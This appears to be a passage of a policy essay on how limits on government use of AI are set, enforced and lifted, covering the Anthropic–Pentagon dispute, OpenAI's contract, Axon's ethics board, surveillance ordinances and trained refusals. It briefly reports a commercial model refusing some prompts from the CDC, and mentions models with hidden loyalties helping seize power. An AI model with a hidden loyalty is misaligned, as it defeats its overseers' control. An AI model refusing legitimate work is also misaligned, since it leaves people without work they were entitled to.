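National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* attributes much of the difference to the wording of the two laws. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic had no hostile motive, but held that the law before it required none. The majority wrote that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now apply the label to any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic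 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

The courts also described the limit differently. Lin described a contract term that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, while the appeals judges stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which can then refuse a task. Both descriptions are partly true. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. If a supplier puts a limit only in the contract, it may have no effect. Training the limit into the model can work, but under the September ruling the government may treat a working limit as manipulation.

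### Who should decide?

The government argues that voters choose a president, not Anthropic, to command the armed forces, and that a commander can't plan an operation around software whose supplier might object halfway through. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits, which he took as a demand for a role in approving operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty such a supplier creates. The two judges who later formed the majority said at a hearing in May that AI models are unpredictable even without a dispute over terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

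Anthropic argues that a company may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. It said it had never objected to particular military operations, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In its February statement, Anthropic added that, as far as it knew, the two exceptions had not delayed the military's adoption of its models.

These two positions conflict less than the dispute suggests. Anthropic could refuse to supply a surveillance tool without deciding what surveillance is acceptable for the whole country, and the Pentagon could insist on its own terms without punishing a company that rejected them. *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) records Lin saying at a March hearing that if the worry was the chain of command, the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude". The punishment is the weakest part of the government's case,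 although one court has upheld a version of it.

"All lawful uses" is also a strange term for holding a deployer to a purpose, because it doesn't state one. The permitted uses grow whenever Congress loosens the law or the government's lawyers interpret it more permissively. Companies can change their terms too, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it unilaterally deleted its ban on military use. The choice in February was between "all lawful uses" and Anthropic's own limits, so either the government or Anthropic could later change what was permitted.

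The published record shows that the Pentagon would not let a supplier rule out either of the two purposes, but not that it planned to use Claude for them. In an interview on 20 November, Michael complained more broadly that Anthropic's terms barred weapons development and "battlefield management applications", according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That does not fit well with Lin's finding that Anthropic had agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on the two purposes.

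### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon and said it had kept similar limits. Sam Altman said the agreement reflected principles that prohibit domestic mass surveillance and require "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). A spokesperson later told The Intercept that the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons.

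It is puzzling that the Pentagon would accept from OpenAI nearly the same terms it had refused from Anthropic. The wording may explain it, since an army could satisfy a requirement of "human responsibility" by naming an officer who answers for a weapon's actions, even if nobody approves each shot. The Pentagon may also have cared more about Anthropic's public criticism than about the terms, as Lin concluded. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival.

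Outsiders can't settle this question because the government blacked out the entire oversight section of OpenAI's contract. The documents released so far for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government has not yet handed over their agreements for classified networks. Two other documents indicated that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refuses requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon said these were drafts released by mistake, and that the final contract has no such provision.

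OpenAI's contract lets it place engineers inside military commands, where they might notice a use that breaks the terms. This is one practical advantage over Anthropic's old arrangement. But the engineers' job is to help officers use the system, and they may need the officers' goodwill to do it.

### How long Claude stayed

The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's order. US forces used Claude in the war, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. The deadline for removing Claude passed in late August. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But people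 familiar with the matter said staff had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence work and in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

The president and the defense secretary had therefore needed 220 days to remove one product from an organisation they command, partly because Palantir had built Claude into Maven. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such tools "are not just plug and play". The government also still wanted Anthropic's capabilities. In April, weeks after the designation, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model to find and fix security flaws, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it.

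Hegseth struggled to end a use that he could order people to stop, so Anthropic had little chance of ending one it couldn't see. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Anthropic had named two uses in advance, which most reviewers don't do, but naming a use doesn't help anyone detect or prevent it.

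The adoption rule described earlier shows how much visibility matters. Suppose that losing Claude would cost the Pentagon 100 million, and that Anthropic would withdraw it if it learned of a forbidden use. If Anthropic has a one-in-fifty chance of finding out, the expected penalty is 2 million, which a determined official might ignore. If an inspector with access to the logs raised that chance to one in two, the expected penalty would be 50 million under the same contract wording. The figures are invented, but they show why the argument over wording got more attention than it deserved, since even Anthropic's preferred text would have deterred very little without an inspector.

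### Can a company's structure keep it to its mission?

Anthropic's refusal is also evidence about whether a developer's own legal structure can restrain it. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, compares three companies that say they exist to benefit humanity. Google belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI, once a non-profit, is now a public benefit corporation, which has to pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with a separate trust. Lévesque concludes that all three favour financial interest whenever it conflicts with their public purpose.

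The record partly supports this. Google dropped its promise not to build weapons, OpenAI began to sell advertising and Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. These companies have different structures but moved in the same direction, so the structures probably do little to hold a company to its original purpose.

However, the word "any" is too strong, because Anthropic refused to sign in February, when managers who cared only about money had good reason to sign. Losing the contract alone was a small sacrifice, since $100 million a year was about 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue, which was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. But Hegseth had spelled out the larger penalty two days before Amodei refused, and Anthropic later told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

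A defender of Lévesque's conclusion could reply that the refusal was good for business. The appeals court noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the ban, and the company went public in November at almost $2 trillion. But Amodei could not have counted on either in February. If every costly refusal is treated as marketing, nothing a company does could count as evidence against the conclusion.

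Anthropic's conduct is still weak evidence that its structure works. The company said in 2023 that the trust's members have no financial stake and can eventually choose most of the board, but that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the members' consent. Amodei and other executives handled the dispute, and they might have acted the same way without the trust. Google had no special structure in 2018, yet it left Project Maven after its employees objected.

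Unlike the others, OpenAI's structure gives outside officials a role. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, let its restructuring go ahead in October 2025 on certain conditions. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors, who may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

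An attorney general can go to court to enforce these conditions. But nearly everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's board when the agreement took effect, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. The special rule for directors covers safety and security, which would not obviously include selling advertising or taking on a new military customer. An attorney general also relies mainly on what OpenAI reports or someone leaks. The agreement is therefore better suited to protecting the foundation's formal powers than to detecting a new purpose.

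### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and most of the body cameras that American police wear, set up an outside ethics board in 2018. In its first report, in June 2019, the board advised against face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not yet reliable enough and worked less well for some groups than others. Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being.

The board had less success in 2022. It voted eight to four against even a small police trial of a drone armed with a Taser. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. The company paused the project within days, but nine of the twelve board members resigned.

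The Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras in December 2025 that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon called the test early field research and said the technology had become more accurate. Barry Friedman, who chaired Axon's ethics board until the resignations, objected that the company was going ahead without enough public debate or outside testing.

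It isn't clear that Axon broke its word, because the 2019 advice was based on the technology's failings at the time, and a limit like that stops applying once the failings are fixed. Anthropic's exception for autonomous weapons has the same weakness, because Amodei defended it by saying that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough. Its exception for surveillance should last longer, since more accurate software would make mass surveillance more worrying.

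Resignation was also the only penalty the board's members could impose, and they could use it only once. The resignations embarrassed Axon, but they also meant that the people who knew most about its earlier promises had left the board by the time face recognition came back.

### Laws that make the police ask again

Since 2016, about two dozen US cities and counties have passed surveillance ordinances, many based on an ACLU model. These typically require the council to vote in public before the police acquire surveillance technology, and again before the police use it for a purpose the council has not approved. Under such a law, the council in the earlier example would have had to vote before detectives used its number-plate cameras to search for people by their clothing.

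The requirement works only if officials recognise that it applies. In *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019), Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied Seattle's ordinance and efforts in five other cities, and found notable cases in which city employees did not realise that a surveillance technology relied on algorithms or machine learning. An employee who does not know that a system contains AI is unlikely to notice when an update gives it a new ability.

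Police have also knowingly evaded these laws. San Francisco banned its own departments from using face recognition in 2019, but The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's police had asked other agencies to run searches for them at least five times. Police in Austin, Texas, which also had a ban, had done so at least 13 times. In New Orleans, an ordinance limited face recognition to searches for particular suspects in violent crimes and required police to report to the council. The Post found in 2025 that officers had received live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras for two years. The alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests, none of which appeared in the reports.

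These cases show that breaches can last for years, but not how common they are, because reporters investigate where they expect to find them. Nobody has published a compliance rate for these ordinances. To estimate one, an auditor could randomly sample approved systems in twenty cities and compare each council's approval with the search logs, including searches that other agencies ran at the department's request.

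Those who make a rule can also lawfully relax it, though in San Francisco this took a public campaign and a vote. Proposition E, which the city's voters passed in March 2024, lets the police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy for it to the city's governing board. After a year, officers rely on the tool and can point to arrests it helped them make, which makes it much harder for the board to refuse.

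Expiry dates put the burden of argument on those who want to keep a power, rather than on those who want to end it. Their record in American surveillance law is mixed. Congress set Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let investigators demand business records, to expire at the end of 2005, then renewed it several times. Meanwhile, the government was using it to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, without the knowledge of the public or many legislators. After Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, exposed the programme in 2013, Congress used the next deadline to end the bulk collection in 2015. The section lapsed in 2020 when the two houses and the president could not agree on a renewal.

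The early renewals did little because most of the people voting didn't know what they were renewing. A council that set a two-year limit on its cameras would therefore benefit from requiring a sample of the search logs before each vote. Penalties for individuals also help. Under Singapore's law on contact-tracing data, officials could be imprisoned for using the data outside the permitted purposes, which is a much stronger deterrent than bad publicity.

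### Limits inside the model

A limit built into the AI system could prevent a breach, so that nobody has to discover it afterwards. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups proposes that developers train their models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and write the same rule into their contracts with governments. Outside experts would test whether a model follows the rule and whether it has a hidden loyalty. Anthropic has adopted part of this proposal. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants the model to behave and forbids it to help any person or group, including Anthropic, take illegitimate and extreme control over society.

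Such a rule would restore some of the protection that now comes from rulers needing other people's cooperation, since a model that refused would be a little like a soldier refusing an order. But the developer can remove the rule by training another version. Anthropic noted that the constitution covers its general-access models and that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. The Pentagon's versions of Claude already had fewer restrictions than the public one. The deployers best placed to attempt a coup are therefore also the most likely to obtain a model without the rule.

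The September ruling makes this harder. If the test is what a supplier's training does, regardless of the supplier's reasons, a government could in principle claim that an unconstitutional order is lawful and exclude a developer whose model refuses to help with it. The judges were not considering a case like that, and a court might well find that the ruling doesn't apply to it. But a developer that depends on government contracts now has a reason to train fewer refusals into its models.

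Forethought's other main proposal is to share access to the strongest systems, so that no small group has sole use of them. Developers would give several independent parties comparable capabilities, legislators and courts would have their own technical experts, and armies would buy from more than one company.

Having several suppliers makes it harder for one developer to control an army through AI with a hidden loyalty, but the Pentagon dispute shows that it also weakens any supplier that tries to limit what the army does with its AI. Hegseth could reject Anthropic's terms because three other companies were available. Sharing access would restrain a government only if the suppliers all kept some of the same limits, or if the law imposed the same limits on all of them.

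### Who can lift each limit

| Limit | Who can change it | Who can see a breach | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's contract term | The supplier and customer together, or the customer by switching | Usually only the customer's staff | The supplier may withdraw, so months of disruption |
| "All lawful uses" | Legislators and courts; in practice also government lawyers | Inspectors, courts, leakers | Whatever penalty the law already sets |
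| OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general | OpenAI and the attorneys general | Directors and the safety committee | Investigation or a lawsuit |
| Anthropic's trust | A large majority of shareholders, on the 2023 terms | Trustees, if the company informs them | Trustees may choose different directors |
| Advisory board | The company | Board members, if the company informs them | Resignations and bad publicity |
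| Surveillance ordinance | The council or voters | Auditors, journalists, residents who obtain records | Often only bad publicity |
| Expiry date | The legislature | Legislators, if officials disclose the use | Legislators may let the power lapse |
| Refusal trained into a model | The developer, or a customer that can retrain the model | The user, and testers with access | The task fails, unless the user finds a way round |
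| Shared access | Whoever controls the strongest models | The other parties with access | Others may expose or resist the attempt |

In most rows, either the people a limit restrains can change it themselves, or the people who would object to a breach can't see it. Surveillance ordinances do comparatively well on both counts, because changing one takes a public vote and public records let outsiders check compliance. They are weak in the last column, because a police chief who ignores the ordinance may face no penalty beyond an uncomfortable council meeting.

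A trained refusal has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, since it stops the task at once but the developer can remove it in private. Combining the two would offset some of the weaknesses of each. The council could require its supplier to keep searches for people switched off until the council votes to allow them, and to give an outside auditor access to a record of every change to the settings. Detectives who wanted to trace someone by their clothing would have to ask the council first. But they could still send a description to a neighbouring force whose council had never passed such a law.
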